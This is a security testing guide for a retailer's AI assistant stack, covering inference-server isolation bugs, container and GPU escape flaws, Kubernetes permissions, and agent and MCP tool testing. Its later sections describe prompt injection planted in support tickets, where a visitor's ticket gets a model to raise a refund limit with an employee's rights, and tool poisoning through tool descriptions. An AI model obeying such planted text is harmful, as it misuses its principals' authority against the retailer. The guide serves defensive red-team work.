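In about two minutes, GRIEF found a crash in SGLang caused by a combination of valid events. The 53-event trace mixes requests for the base model with requests for two adapters while the cache is nearly full. SGLang's record of which adapters are loaded becomes incorrect, and the server crashes. Its logs don't show the cause because it handles other requests normally before the crash, but replaying the saved trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

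The slowdown is the best-documented finding. Eight test clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM and received their first token after a median of 12.1 milliseconds. Another client then began sending the same unusual but valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. The delay returned to normal when that client stopped.

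Zhao and colleagues put the increase at 1,361 times. The percentiles they published give factors from about 1,150 to 1,550. All these figures understate the damage because they leave out requests that never got a first token. The retailer needs to limit how much work a single request can trigger. A limit on simultaneous requests per customer wouldn't have helped, since the attacker used only one.

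Whether the retailer's customers could cause such a slowdown depends on what they control. The agent framework builds the requests, so a customer normally supplies only text. An intruder in the import job's container, which can reach the server directly, could set every option in a request.

### Did one user's request alter another's answer?

Most alarmingly, one user's request could change the answer another user received. Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school arithmetic problems under three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected cache bug. On one problem, the model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but 63 in all ten alongside the triggering request, because it left out one of the three numbers it had to add. The ordinary request made no difference.

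No text leaked from one request to the other. When the researchers replaced the trigger's wording with unrelated text, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same, so an attacker could not have chosen what the victim read.

The cache may not have been at fault. The paper cites CVE-2026-7141 for this bug, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks that record as disputed and says the proposed patch didn't fix the problem. OSV also quotes a third party who gives a harmless explanation: vLLM batches requests by arrival time, and different batches can use different GPU routines, which round numbers slightly differently.

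Rounding could still explain the published examples. In the problem above, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", which looks like a near tie that rounding could tip, and the wrong sum comes only later. Testing with an ordinary neighbor doesn't rule out rounding either, because that neighbor may produce a different grouping from the trigger. However, Zhao and colleagues say that developers reproduced and acknowledged all seven isolation failures, and the near-tie rule is meant to filter out rounding. The evidence that one client can starve the others is much stronger than the evidence that one can corrupt another's answer.

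If the assistant quotes the wrong refund because another customer was online, the retailer has a problem whether the cause was rounding or a cache bug. But only a cache bug could also expose private text. In October 2026, a GitHub user alleged that outsiders could read different tenants' cached data in LMCache without logging in, though The Hacker News notes that the maintainers hadn't confirmed it.

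### A small isolation test for the retailer

The team can run a simpler version of these experiments overnight between its two days. It uses a staging server with a dedicated GPU and the same version, model and settings as production. Test client A asks 50 fixed questions about products and orders, while test client B sends messages that each contain a different random canary word. For both, the server always picks the most likely token and records token probabilities.

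A asks every question ten times in each of three rounds, which gives 500 answers per round:

1. A works alone. The testers set aside any question whose answer already varies.
2. B sends ordinary customer messages at the same time.
3. B becomes an awkward neighbor, mixing very short and very long messages, cancelling some halfway, dropping connections and sometimes copying the opening of A's prompts.

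Before starting, the testers check that the alarm works by sending a question from A that contains one of B's canary words and asks the model to repeat it.

| Check | Passes if | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked text | None of B's canary words appears in A's answers | A's and B's requests never overlapped |
| Changed answers | Any differences between rounds begin with near ties and leave the facts the same | The testers compared only the first few words |
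| Delay | A's first tokens arrive within a limit set beforehand | The average leaves out requests that never got an answer |
| Recovery | Delay and memory use return to normal after B stops | Someone restarted the server before the measurement |

A single leaked canary word is a serious finding. If none appears in the 500 answers of the third round, the leak rate under that traffic could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For an assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day, that would be 60 leaks a day. Repeating the third round overnight to produce 30,000 answers, with no leaks, lowers the limit to about 0.01%, or one message a day. Different traffic could still trigger a bug that this pattern doesn't.

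If an answer changes, the testers first apply GRIEF's near-tie rule and then repeat the run with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, a vLLM setting that makes answers independent of how the server groups requests. If the difference disappears, rounding is the likely cause, although the setting also changes how the server runs and could hide a bug that depends on timing. If the difference remains, the team saves the full list of requests and their timing, because the developers need it to reproduce the problem.

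The last check looks for a timing leak. Client A sends a long invented text, and client B then sends the same text and a new one of equal length. If B's first token arrives much sooner for the repeated text, the two clients share cached results. An attacker could then test whether another customer had sent a particular message, but only by guessing the prompt word for word from the beginning. Sharing the cache is harmless for the assistant's standard instructions, which every customer's prompt contains, but it matters more if a short, guessable detail such as an order number comes right after them.

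## Testing containers, graphics processors and cluster permissions

An intruder who takes over the inference server starts inside its container. The team has three tester-days to find out what that intruder could reach, including the host machine, the other containers and the model providers' keys. Under the scope, the retailer gives the testers a command line inside the staging copy of the container.

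### What separates a container from its host

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel treats differently from the rest, though from the inside it looks like a separate computer. The kernel uses mainly four features to separate these processes from the others.

| Feature | What it restricts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes, users and network connections a program can see | Anything the operator shares from the host |
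| Control groups | How much processor time and memory a program can use | Usually, use of GPU memory |
| Capabilities | Which of about 40 separate administrator rights a program has | Actions that need no special right |
| System-call filters | Which requests a program can make to the kernel | Flaws behind the requests that the filter allows |

All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in a part of the kernel that every container is allowed to use can defeat all four features at once. In September 2026, the security company DepthFirst published such a flaw, CVE-2026-80521. It is in the code for local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) explains that Docker's and Kubernetes' default filters allow these sockets, and that an intruder could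 use the flaw to become administrator of the host. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw on August 6, but on September 23, 48 days later, attack code was public and Ubuntu still had no patch.

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April, dates back to a 2017 kernel version. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) recommends patching Kubernetes machines and container hosts as soon as possible. AI tools helped researchers find both flaws, so the retailer should expect more of them. Attackers also still exploit old ones. In June 2026, CISA warned that they were exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022, and Kaspersky had already reported its use in supply-chain attacks, according to the Taiwanese news site iThome's *容器逃逸*.

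Testers can check for these flaws without attack code by comparing the kernel each machine is running with the distribution's list of fixed versions. The running kernel may be older than the installed one if nobody has restarted the machine since the update.

Testers also check that the container has a system-call filter, because Kubernetes applies none unless the container's or machine's settings enable one. Inside the container, the line "Seccomp: 2" in `/proc/self/status` means a filter is active.

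### Settings that give a container too much

Engineers usually loosen a container's settings to get something working, which with AI software is often the GPU. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Most of these settings are in the pod's description.

| Setting | What it grants | Why AI teams choose it | How to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
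| Running as root, the administrator account | Control of the container's files and a better start for many escapes | Many GPU images use root by default | Run `id` in the container | Build the image with an ordinary user |
| Privileged mode | The host's devices and nearly all administrator rights | The GPU becomes visible at once | Search running pods for `privileged: true` | Request the GPU through NVIDIA's device plugin |
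| Extra capabilities | Single administrator rights, some of them very broad | GPU profiling and monitoring tools ask for them | Read the "CapEff" line in `/proc/self/status` | Drop all, then add back what proves necessary |
| Container runtime's socket | The power to start any container on that machine | Jobs in the cluster build images or collect logs | Search the container for the socket | Use a build tool that doesn't need it |
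| Host folder | Whatever the folder holds | Several containers share one model cache | List the mounted folders | Use a storage volume that holds only models |
| Host networking | The host's network interfaces and local-only services | Traffic between GPU machines is faster | Search for `hostNetwork: true` | Use the normal pod network |
| Host shared memory | Memory that programs on the host share | PyTorch jobs outgrow the small default | Search for `hostIPC: true` | Give the pod its own in-memory volume |
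| Writable model volume | The power to replace the model | The server downloads models itself | Try to create a marker file | Mount it read-only; let only the intake job write |
| Secrets in images or environment variables | The secrets, for anyone who gets the image or enters the container | It's the quickest way to supply a model-hub token | Search every image layer and list the variables' names | Supply secrets as files at startup and replace the old ones |

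Several common fixes don't work. For example, sharing the runtime's socket as "read-only" stops a program in the container from deleting or replacing the socket file, but the program can still send commands through the socket. The testers prove this in staging by using the socket to start an empty, labelled container.

Deleting a secret from an image often fails too. An image consists of layers, and a file added in one layer stays there even if a later layer deletes it. The testers therefore save the image and search each layer. If they find a key, the retailer has to replace it, because copies of the old image may survive in caches.

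Some programs need root inside their container. A user namespace can map that root to an ordinary user on the host, and in Kubernetes, `hostUsers: false` turns this on. GPU containers don't always work in a user namespace, so the testers load the model and send it a few prompts before they recommend the setting.

### Permissions in the cluster

The second group of mistakes gives the intruder a route to other parts of the cluster without any escape to the host.

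| Weakness | What it grants | Why it is common | How to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic service-account token | Whatever that account may do in the cluster | Kubernetes adds it by default | Look for the token file in the container | Set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` |
| Broad cluster role | Often every stored secret | Installers for machine-learning platforms ask for it | Run `kubectl auth can-i --list` as each account | Limit the role to one part of the cluster and named items |
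| Reachable cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account | Pods use them to download models from cloud storage | Request a harmless page, such as the machine's name | Block the address; give each pod its own cloud identity |
| Missing network rules | A connection to every other pod | It is the Kubernetes default, and training jobs use many ports | Connect to a canary service from the container | Deny everything, then allow named routes |
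| Open notebook or dashboard | Often the power to run code | Analysts want quick access | Scan from a neighboring pod and the office network | Require a login and remove any powerful token behind it |

A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. If the inference server never calls the cluster's control interface, it doesn't need a service account token. Testers can remove the token in staging to see whether anything breaks.

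The testers check whether the account can "list" secrets or create pods, as well as whether it can "get" secrets. Listing secrets also returns their contents. Permission to create pods is almost as powerful, because a new pod can load any secret from its own namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster) and use any service account there. To demonstrate this, the testers use the inference server's token to start an empty pod that loads a canary secret.

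Network rules need a live test because Kubernetes accepts them without an error even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce them. Testers try to connect from the inference container to a canary service that the rules forbid and to another that they allow. If both connections fail, the cause is probably a fault unrelated to the rules.

One setting can also undo another. On Amazon's cloud, the retailer can stop ordinary pods from getting credentials by requiring tokens for the metadata service and limiting its replies to one network hop. A pod with host networking can still get the credentials because it is on the machine's own network.

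Dashboards can leak or fail even when they can't run code. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that hundreds of exposed GPU servers were vulnerable to a flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which supplies GPU measurements to monitoring systems. If an attacker crashed the exporter, defenders would lose measurements that could show someone else using their GPUs, though the crash itself would steal nothing. The exporter also needs the broad `SYS_ADMIN` capability for some measurements, so the testers check whether the retailer uses them.

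### What a benchmark check can miss

Kubernetes has three Pod Security Standards. "Privileged" allows everything. "Baseline" forbids privileged mode, host networking, host shared memory and host folders, and limits extra capabilities. "Restricted" also requires the pod to run as a non-root user, use a system-call filter and drop nearly all its capabilities. An inference server that gets its GPU through the device plugin can usually meet the restricted standard. Driver installers usually can't, so they should run in a separate namespace.

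The cluster can enforce a standard, or only warn about violations or record them. Enforcement applies only when a pod starts, so a privileged pod that is already running keeps running after an engineer turns enforcement on. The testers submit one pod that obeys the standard and several that each break a single rule in a server-side dry run, which runs the cluster's checks on each request without starting any pods. They then check the pods already running against the same rules.

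The standards cover only the pod's own settings. A pod can meet the restricted standard and still write to the model store, contact every service and hold a token that grants access to read every secret.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a longer benchmark, with separate editions for managed clusters on the large clouds. The open-source program kube-bench automates many of its checks but leaves others, including several on roles and network rules, for manual review. A retailer that counts only the failures will overlook these manual checks. The US National Security Agency and CISA recommend much the same measures in their 2022 hardening guide, including non-root containers, read-only file systems and separated networks.

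A benchmark program checks settings one at a time, and its score gives a missing log option as much weight as an account that can read the provider keys. It can't detect that the retailer's conversion job opens files the inference server can write. It also won't normally check the NVIDIA software on the host, because the benchmark covers Kubernetes.

### Flaws in the programs that start containers

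Kubernetes passes the job of creating containers to a runtime such as containerd, which usually calls a small program named runc. On a GPU machine, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the new container to the GPU's device files and libraries. Both runc and the toolkit need administrator rights on the host, and both process an image that a stranger may have built.

| Flaw | Program | Affected | Fixed in |
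|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA toolkit | 1.16.1 and earlier, in the default configuration | 1.16.2, incompletely; then 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA toolkit | Through 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in one mode | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 | runc | All known versions, or nearly all | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc | Under containerd and Podman, not Docker | 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 |
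| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA toolkit | Through 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The 2024 flaw in the NVIDIA toolkit was a race between a check and the action that followed it. It could give an attacker control of the host, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, later revealed that NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, iThome reports. The remaining problem has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, so a scanner that checked only for the first identifier would have cleared a host that still had the problem.

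In the 2025 flaw, a helper program that prepares the container ran on the host with administrator rights but accepted settings from the container's image. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the range of affected versions and warns that the danger is greatest where several customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. Operators who can't update can turn the helper off. Wiz advises first patching hosts that run public or untrusted images, whether or not they are exposed to the internet, because the attack arrives inside an image.

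NVIDIA published the 2026 flaw on July 1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), but the fixed package for Amazon Linux did not come out until July 20, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's criteria.

NVIDIA and Amazon scored this flaw 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10, but they assumed different attacks. NVIDIA assumed an attacker who already has limited access and doesn't need a user to do anything, while Amazon assumed one who has no access and relies on a user's action. The retailer should test both cases. It can check whether an intruder in the inference container can start a new pod, and whether an engineer can start an image from an unknown source.

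Testers have to look for the toolkit on the host, because it isn't in the inference server's image or that image's SBOM. Some machines have two copies, one from the operating system's packages and one from NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software in a cluster. Updating the first doesn't help if the runtime uses the second, so testers read the runtime's configuration to find which copy it calls, then check that copy's version.

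The three 2025 flaws in runc let a malicious container setup make runc write to kernel control files that no container should be able to change. Each could lead to a complete escape from the container. Sarai (2025) notes in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that the attacks need a container with specially prepared mounts, so a company that runs only trusted images is much less exposed. But instructions in a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can also set up such mounts, so the retailer's build machines and cluster both need the fix.

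CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an overview from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, lists severity scores of 7.3. Sarai points out that these scores describe the risk for runc alone and would probably be much higher for networked systems such as Kubernetes.

Running containers as an ordinary user, or with a user namespace that doesn't map the host's root account, would have helped against the first two flaws. The third flaw bypassed AppArmor and SELinux, which add access rules to Linux. To guard against it, Sarai recommends running runc itself without administrator rights. A retailer that relied on AppArmor instead of using non-root containers would have had no second barrier.

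The 2026 successor shows why testers should read more than the title of an advisory. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) rates it 3.3 out of 10, although a malicious image that affects files on the host sounds like another escape. The rating is low because an attacker could only delete files with one particular name or create a short list of mostly harmless links. The flaw affected users of containerd, which is common in Kubernetes clusters, but not Docker users. The retailer should install this fix with its routine updates.

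Most of the flaws in the table require starting a new container. An intruder inside the inference server can therefore use them only with permission to create pods or access to the runtime's socket. A token with broad permissions is much more dangerous on a machine with an old toolkit, so testers should report the two weaknesses together.

### The GPU driver

The driver is different because an inference server sends it commands all the time. The driver's main part runs in the host's kernel, and the container must have access to it. An intruder in the inference container could therefore reach a driver flaw without starting anything new.

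NHN Cloud, a large South Korean cloud provider, disclosed a breach on December 6, 2026 in which attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to break into containers and install malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The company also found that the attackers had compromised a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps customers separate. Some customers' virtual machines on it had communicated with an outside address, but the company had not confirmed any theft of personal data.

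NHN Cloud has not named the flaws. NVIDIA published five serious driver flaws on September 30, two months before the first recorded attempt, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used them. Prompt updates would have stopped an attack that used those five, but if the flaws were new, only limits on what a compromised machine could reach would have helped.

On rented machines, the retailer first has to find out who updates the driver, which may differ between GPU machines it manages itself and those in a managed service. After NVIDIA disclosed an earlier group of driver flaws in May 2026, OSG (2026), a US consortium for research computing, advised its members to update shared GPU systems and those that run outsiders' software first. It also warned that some driver updates require a restart. Teams often delay these updates because a restart takes the model offline unless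 another machine can serve it. The testers can ask the engineers to update one staging machine and time the whole process, from moving the work elsewhere to the first answer after the restart.

### What GPU sharing separates

A GPU is expensive, so companies often let several containers use one. The methods differ a great deal in what they separate.

| Method | What it separates | What containers still share or can disturb |
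|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing: programs take turns | Each program's memory addresses | Total memory, which one program can use up; the driver |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS): programs run at once | On modern GPUs, each program's memory addresses | Some faults, which can stop the other programs; the driver |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG): the hardware is split into as many as seven parts | Memory, cache, computing units and most faults | The driver, the toolkit and the host's kernel |
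| Virtual GPU: each virtual machine gets a share | The virtual machines' kernels | NVIDIA's management software on the host |
| Whole GPU assigned to one virtual machine | The GPU and the driver, which runs inside the virtual machine | The host's virtual-machine software |

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is good at keeping one customer's job from slowing down another's, but it protects less well against an intruder who attacks the driver, because the containers on all seven parts of the GPU normally share one driver.

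If the retailer shares a GPU, the testers first ask the cloud provider which sharing method it uses. They then run two containers on a staging GPU that nobody outside the exercise can use. One requests more and more GPU memory while the other answers fixed questions, and the testers record whether the answers slow down or stop. Next, the first container fills its GPU memory with a marker pattern and exits, and the second requests memory and searches it for the pattern. Any match is a serious finding. To confirm that the search works, the testers run it once in the container that wrote the pattern, before that container releases the memory.

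### Counting what the intruder can reach

On the third day, the testers combine their results into a graph. Each point is a component or a secret, and an arrow from one point to another means that an intruder who controls the first can reach the second. The blast radius of the inference container is every point that an intruder can reach by following arrows from it.

Suppose the staging cluster stores eight secrets for the assistant: the two providers' keys, the payment credential, the passwords for the order database, document store and image store, the helpdesk token and the model-hub token. The machine's cloud credential is a ninth. The testers find three routes out of the container:

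- **Token:** inference container → cluster control interface → all eight stored secrets.
- **Folder:** inference container → model store → conversion job → control interface → the same eight secrets. The container can write to the model store, and the conversion job opens pickle files from it without restrictions. The job also has a token as broad as the inference server's.
- **Network:** inference container → gateway, agent framework, document store and the three tool servers. It can also contact the metadata service, which supplies the cloud credential.

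The intruder can use ten services: the six on the network, the control interface, the metadata service, the model store and the conversion job. The conversion job can contact everything the inference container can.

The retailer now tries three fixes on the inference container. It removes the token, makes the model folder read-only, and adds network rules that allow connections only to the model store and the control interface.

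| Fixes in place | Secrets the intruder can reach | Services that accept the intruder's requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 |
| Token removed | 9 | 10 |
| Token removed, folder read-only | 2 | 8 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Folder read-only and network rules, but token left in place | 8 | 2 |

Removing the inference container's token or adding network rules does not stop the intruder if either is done alone, because the intruder can still plant a file in the model store and use the conversion job's token. A read-only folder alone blocks the route through the conversion job, but the intruder can still reach all nine secrets with the inference container's own token and network access.

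With the token gone and the folder read-only, only the model-hub token and the cloud credential remain within reach. The network rules then block access to the cloud credential. The server needs the model-hub token to download its model, but the retailer could remove that token too by having the intake job make all the downloads.

An engineer who applied the first fix and reran a benchmark would have passed one more check without changing what an intruder could steal. The testers therefore recalculate the whole graph after each fix. They also confirm every arrow in staging by reading a canary secret or contacting a canary service, because a permission that looks usable in a configuration file may fail in practice, and one that looks blocked may work.

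The totals give every secret equal weight, so the password for the image store counts as much as the credential that moves customers' money. They also leave out what each secret gives access to. For the retailer's first harmful outcome, it matters more whether the intruder can reach the two provider keys. The intruder can reach them in the first two rows and the last. In the third row the keys are out of reach, but the gateway still accepts the intruder's requests, so a flaw in the gateway might expose them.

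The graph also leaves out the case where the intruder escapes to the host. To simulate an escape without attack code, the retailer gives the testers administrator rights on one staging GPU machine for the last few hours. They list the secrets of every pod there and repeat the count. If the gateway runs on the same machine, an escape exposes both provider keys even with the three fixes in place. Kubernetes can keep the gateway on separate machines, which costs little when the gateway doesn't need a GPU. The testers can verify the separation by checking where the cluster places the gateway after a restart.

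### Ordinary containers or something stronger

According to The Hacker News, DepthFirst argues that companies should no longer treat containers as a security boundary, because AI has made kernel flaws much easier to find. It recommends using small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Wiz also advises using at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, especially where customers share machines.

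The main choices work differently with GPUs:

- **gVisor** puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, which protects against many kernel flaws. For GPU work, however, it passes commands on to the host's NVIDIA driver, so flaws in the commands that it allows through remain reachable.
- **Kata Containers** runs each pod in a small virtual machine. If that machine gets a whole GPU, the driver runs inside it, and an intruder who exploits the driver controls only the virtual machine at first.
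- **An ordinary virtual machine** for each application gives similar separation with tools that many companies already have, but it takes longer to start and more work to manage.

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate the code they run. In October 2026, a researcher showed that code in a virtual machine could read the host's memory through a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the attack worked on the cloud company Vercel's well-hardened live sandboxes and retrieved about 32 bytes with each network packet. At that rate, copying a gigabyte takes about 31 million packets, or just over five minutes at 100,000 packets a second. The researcher also took control of a host, though only on test machines. Vercel says nobody demonstrated access to a customer's files or secrets.

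Sharing folders with the host can also weaken a virtual machine's isolation. Docker Sandboxes, which isolates AI agents in virtual machines, offers this feature. CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes* describes a flaw in the feature on Macs that let a program inside the virtual machine reach any host file the virtual-machine software could access. If the retailer moves the inference server into a virtual machine but shares the model store with it, the testers need to repeat the folder tests.

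On this evidence, virtual machines are clearly a stronger barrier than ordinary containers. An intruder in a container can make hundreds of different system calls directly to the host's kernel. An intruder in a virtual machine has to attack that machine's own kernel first, then find a flaw in the much smaller set of functions the host provides to the machine.

How much a virtual machine slows inference depends on the model and the hardware, so the testers measure it. Most of the calculation happens on the GPU, and assigning the GPU to a virtual machine adds little delay there. Delays are more likely in loading the model, preparing batches on the CPU and moving data between several GPUs. The testers run the same recorded traffic with and without the virtual machine, using the same model and driver version, and compare startup time, the delay before the first token, and tokens per second under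 full load.

Suppose the server produces 2,000 tokens a second in an ordinary container and 1,920 in a virtual machine, a loss of 4%. If the retailer keeps 20 GPUs fully busy at its peak, it would need

20 / 0.96 ≈ 20.8 GPUs,

so it has to rent one more. The larger expense may come from giving up sharing. If two small models now share a GPU by taking turns, and each virtual machine needs a whole one, the retailer pays for twice as many GPUs for those models.

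The retailer should move the conversion job to a virtual machine first, because it opens files from strangers, usually needs no GPU and can wait a few extra seconds to start. There is a similar case for moving the analysts' notebooks if they load downloaded models. The inference server runs one approved model from a read-only folder, so it can reasonably stay in an ordinary container, provided that the machine holds no other component's secrets and somebody updates its kernel, driver and toolkit promptly. A company that runs its customers' own code or models on shared GPUs needs virtual machines from the start.

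## Testing gateways, agent frameworks and tool servers

Even when every container is well isolated, the orchestration layer needs access to keys, customer records and money. The gateway stores the keys for both model providers. The agent framework turns the model's answers into actions, and each tool server carries out those actions with its own credential, such as a database password. The team has two tester-days for the gateway and two for the framework, document store and tool servers.

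The retailer's tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the framework connects to one, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each. The framework puts these descriptions in the prompt, and the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.

### Whose identity each step uses

Suppose a logged-in customer, Ana, asks for a refund on an order.

| Step | Identity used | What that identity can do |
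|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser sends her message to the framework | Ana's login | See her own orders |
| The framework searches the document store | The framework's password | Read every document |
| The framework sends the prompt to the gateway | The framework's gateway key | Use all three models |
| The gateway forwards it to a commercial provider | The retailer's provider key | Spend the retailer's money |
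| The framework passes the model's request to the refund server | The framework's tool key | Request a refund on any order |
| The refund server pays | The retailer's payment credential | Refund any customer |

Only the first step uses Ana's login. Later requests use other logins and include at most her customer number, and every program acting for her has more rights than she does. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy if someone with fewer rights can get it to misuse its rights.

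If Ana gives a stranger's order number, the model may copy it into its request, and a refund server that checks only the framework's key will pay. If refunds go only to the original card, Ana gains nothing, but the retailer still loses the money. To prevent this, the framework should take the customer number from Ana's login session, and the refund server should check that the order belongs to that customer. If the model fills in the customer number instead, a customer may be able to get it to use someone else's.

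### Comparing permissions with the policy

The testers first list every tool and the credential behind it, then compare what each credential permits with what the tools need. If the order server only looks up orders and changes addresses, its database account doesn't need permission to change prices. The testers use that account to try to change the price of a test order. If they succeed, an intruder in the order server could also change prices, even though none of the server's tools has that function.

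Next, testers call every tool as each kind of user. OWASP AI Exchange advises sending these calls directly to the component that checks permissions, bypassing the model. If the model refuses a forbidden call, testers may not notice that the permission check is missing, and a rule that exists only in the model's instructions doesn't hold against prompt injection.

Suppose the three servers offer 12 tools, more than the retailer asked for. The assistant's users are visitors who haven't logged in, customers, and support employees, which makes 36 combinations of tool and user type. "Excess" marks a call that worked although the policy forbids it.

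| Tool | Visitor | Customer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a parcel | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up one order | **Excess** | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search all orders | Refused | **Excess** | Allowed |
| Change a delivery address | Refused | **Excess** | Allowed |
| Check a refund's status | **Excess** | Allowed | Allowed |
| Issue a small refund | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Issue a large refund | Refused | Refused | Refused |
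| Change the refund limit | Refused | Refused | **Excess** |
| Open a ticket | **Excess** | Allowed | Refused |
| Read all tickets | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Email any address | Refused | **Excess** | Allowed |
| Export all tickets | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The policy allows 14 combinations and 21 worked, so there are 21 − 14 = 7 excess grants. The subtraction is correct only because all 14 permitted calls worked. If one of them had failed and the total were still 21, there would be 8 excess grants, so the testers compare the table cell by cell. They also repeat the customer's permitted calls with another test customer's order, because "Allowed" in the table doesn't show whose orders the customer can see.

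The testers then rank the seven by what an attacker could reach:

1. **Visitor looks up one order.** Each call returns one record, but the retailer numbers its orders in sequence, so a script could collect them all without an account.
2. **Customer searches all orders.** This exposes the same data, but the attacker needs an account, which the retailer can trace and block.
3. **Employee changes the refund limit.** This removes the cap that protects the retailer from a misled or backdoored model.
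4. **Customer emails any address.** An attacker could send convincing fraud from the retailer's own mail system.
5. **Customer changes a delivery address.** The attacker can redirect parcels one at a time.
6. **Visitor opens a ticket.** On its own, this mostly allows spam.
7. **Visitor checks a refund's status.** This reveals very little.

The sixth grant is more serious when combined with the third. A visitor could write a ticket containing an instruction to raise the refund limit. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize new tickets, the model may follow that instruction, and the resulting call would run with the employee's rights. Someone without an account could then change the limit, so the retailer should fix both grants early.

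### Planting text that asks for an action

To test this route safely, the team adds a canary tool to the staging refund server. The tool does nothing but write one line to a log, and only employees may use it. A tester posing as a visitor then opens a ticket with a sentence asking the reader to call the tool.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending such text through the real import process and confirming that a search retrieves it before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, an empty log might only mean that the ticket never reached the prompt. The guide also recommends planting text in documents that rank low in the search results, and testing long conversations separately from single questions, because a model that does not act on the text at first may do so later.

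The testers count how often the model requests the canary tool separately from how often the server runs it. Suppose the model requests the tool in 6 of 50 conversations with a test customer. The 95% confidence interval for the true request rate is about 6% to 24%. The server's permission check passes this test only if it blocks all six requests. If the server runs any of them, the retailer should fix the check, however rarely the model requests the tool.

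A role check can't stop the attack when an employee is using the assistant, because the employee's role permits the call. The retailer can ask the employee to confirm each risky action, or disable the refund tools while the assistant is reading text from outsiders.

A tool's description can contain the same instruction, an attack known as tool poisoning. To test for this, the testers add the instruction to the parcel-tracking tool's description and ask the model an unrelated question. The model may still follow the instruction because its prompt includes every tool's description.

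### Changing a tool after approval

A tool that was harmless when the retailer approved it may change later. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. About 41% had changed their description or destination without changing any identifier. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

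The registry doesn't record tool definitions at all, so the retailer can't use it to find out whether a description has changed. The testers make four changes in staging, one at a time, and restart the framework after each:

- Rewrite one tool's description.
- Add a tool to an approved server.
- Publish a new version of the server's package.
- Move a hosted server to another address and keep its name.

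In each case, the framework should stop using the changed tool until someone approves it again. The approval request should show the old and new text side by side, because most people will approve a request that only mentions an update. Frameworks that compare only tool names will miss the first change.

Kraishan suggests clients record each server's host and package digest on first use and warn if either changes. The retailer can add a hash of the complete tool list, including descriptions and inputs. These checks don't detect a hosted server that keeps its address and descriptions but starts using the data differently.

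### How many public tools are flawed or malicious

Kraishan scanned the source code of MCP servers, while Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study of server code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for weaknesses in agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for malicious skills.

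| Study | Sample | Result | How the researchers labeled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | About 7.6% with a serious weakness | Pattern matching, corrected with 414 hand labels |
| Earlier code study | 1,899 open-source MCP servers | 7.2% with general flaws; 5.5% with tool poisoning | Code analysis |
| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers, July 2026 | 68 reportable flaws; 91.8% without OAuth | Tests on the running servers |
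| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | 26.1% with a weakness; 5.2% with a severe one | Partly with a language model |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Observed behavior |

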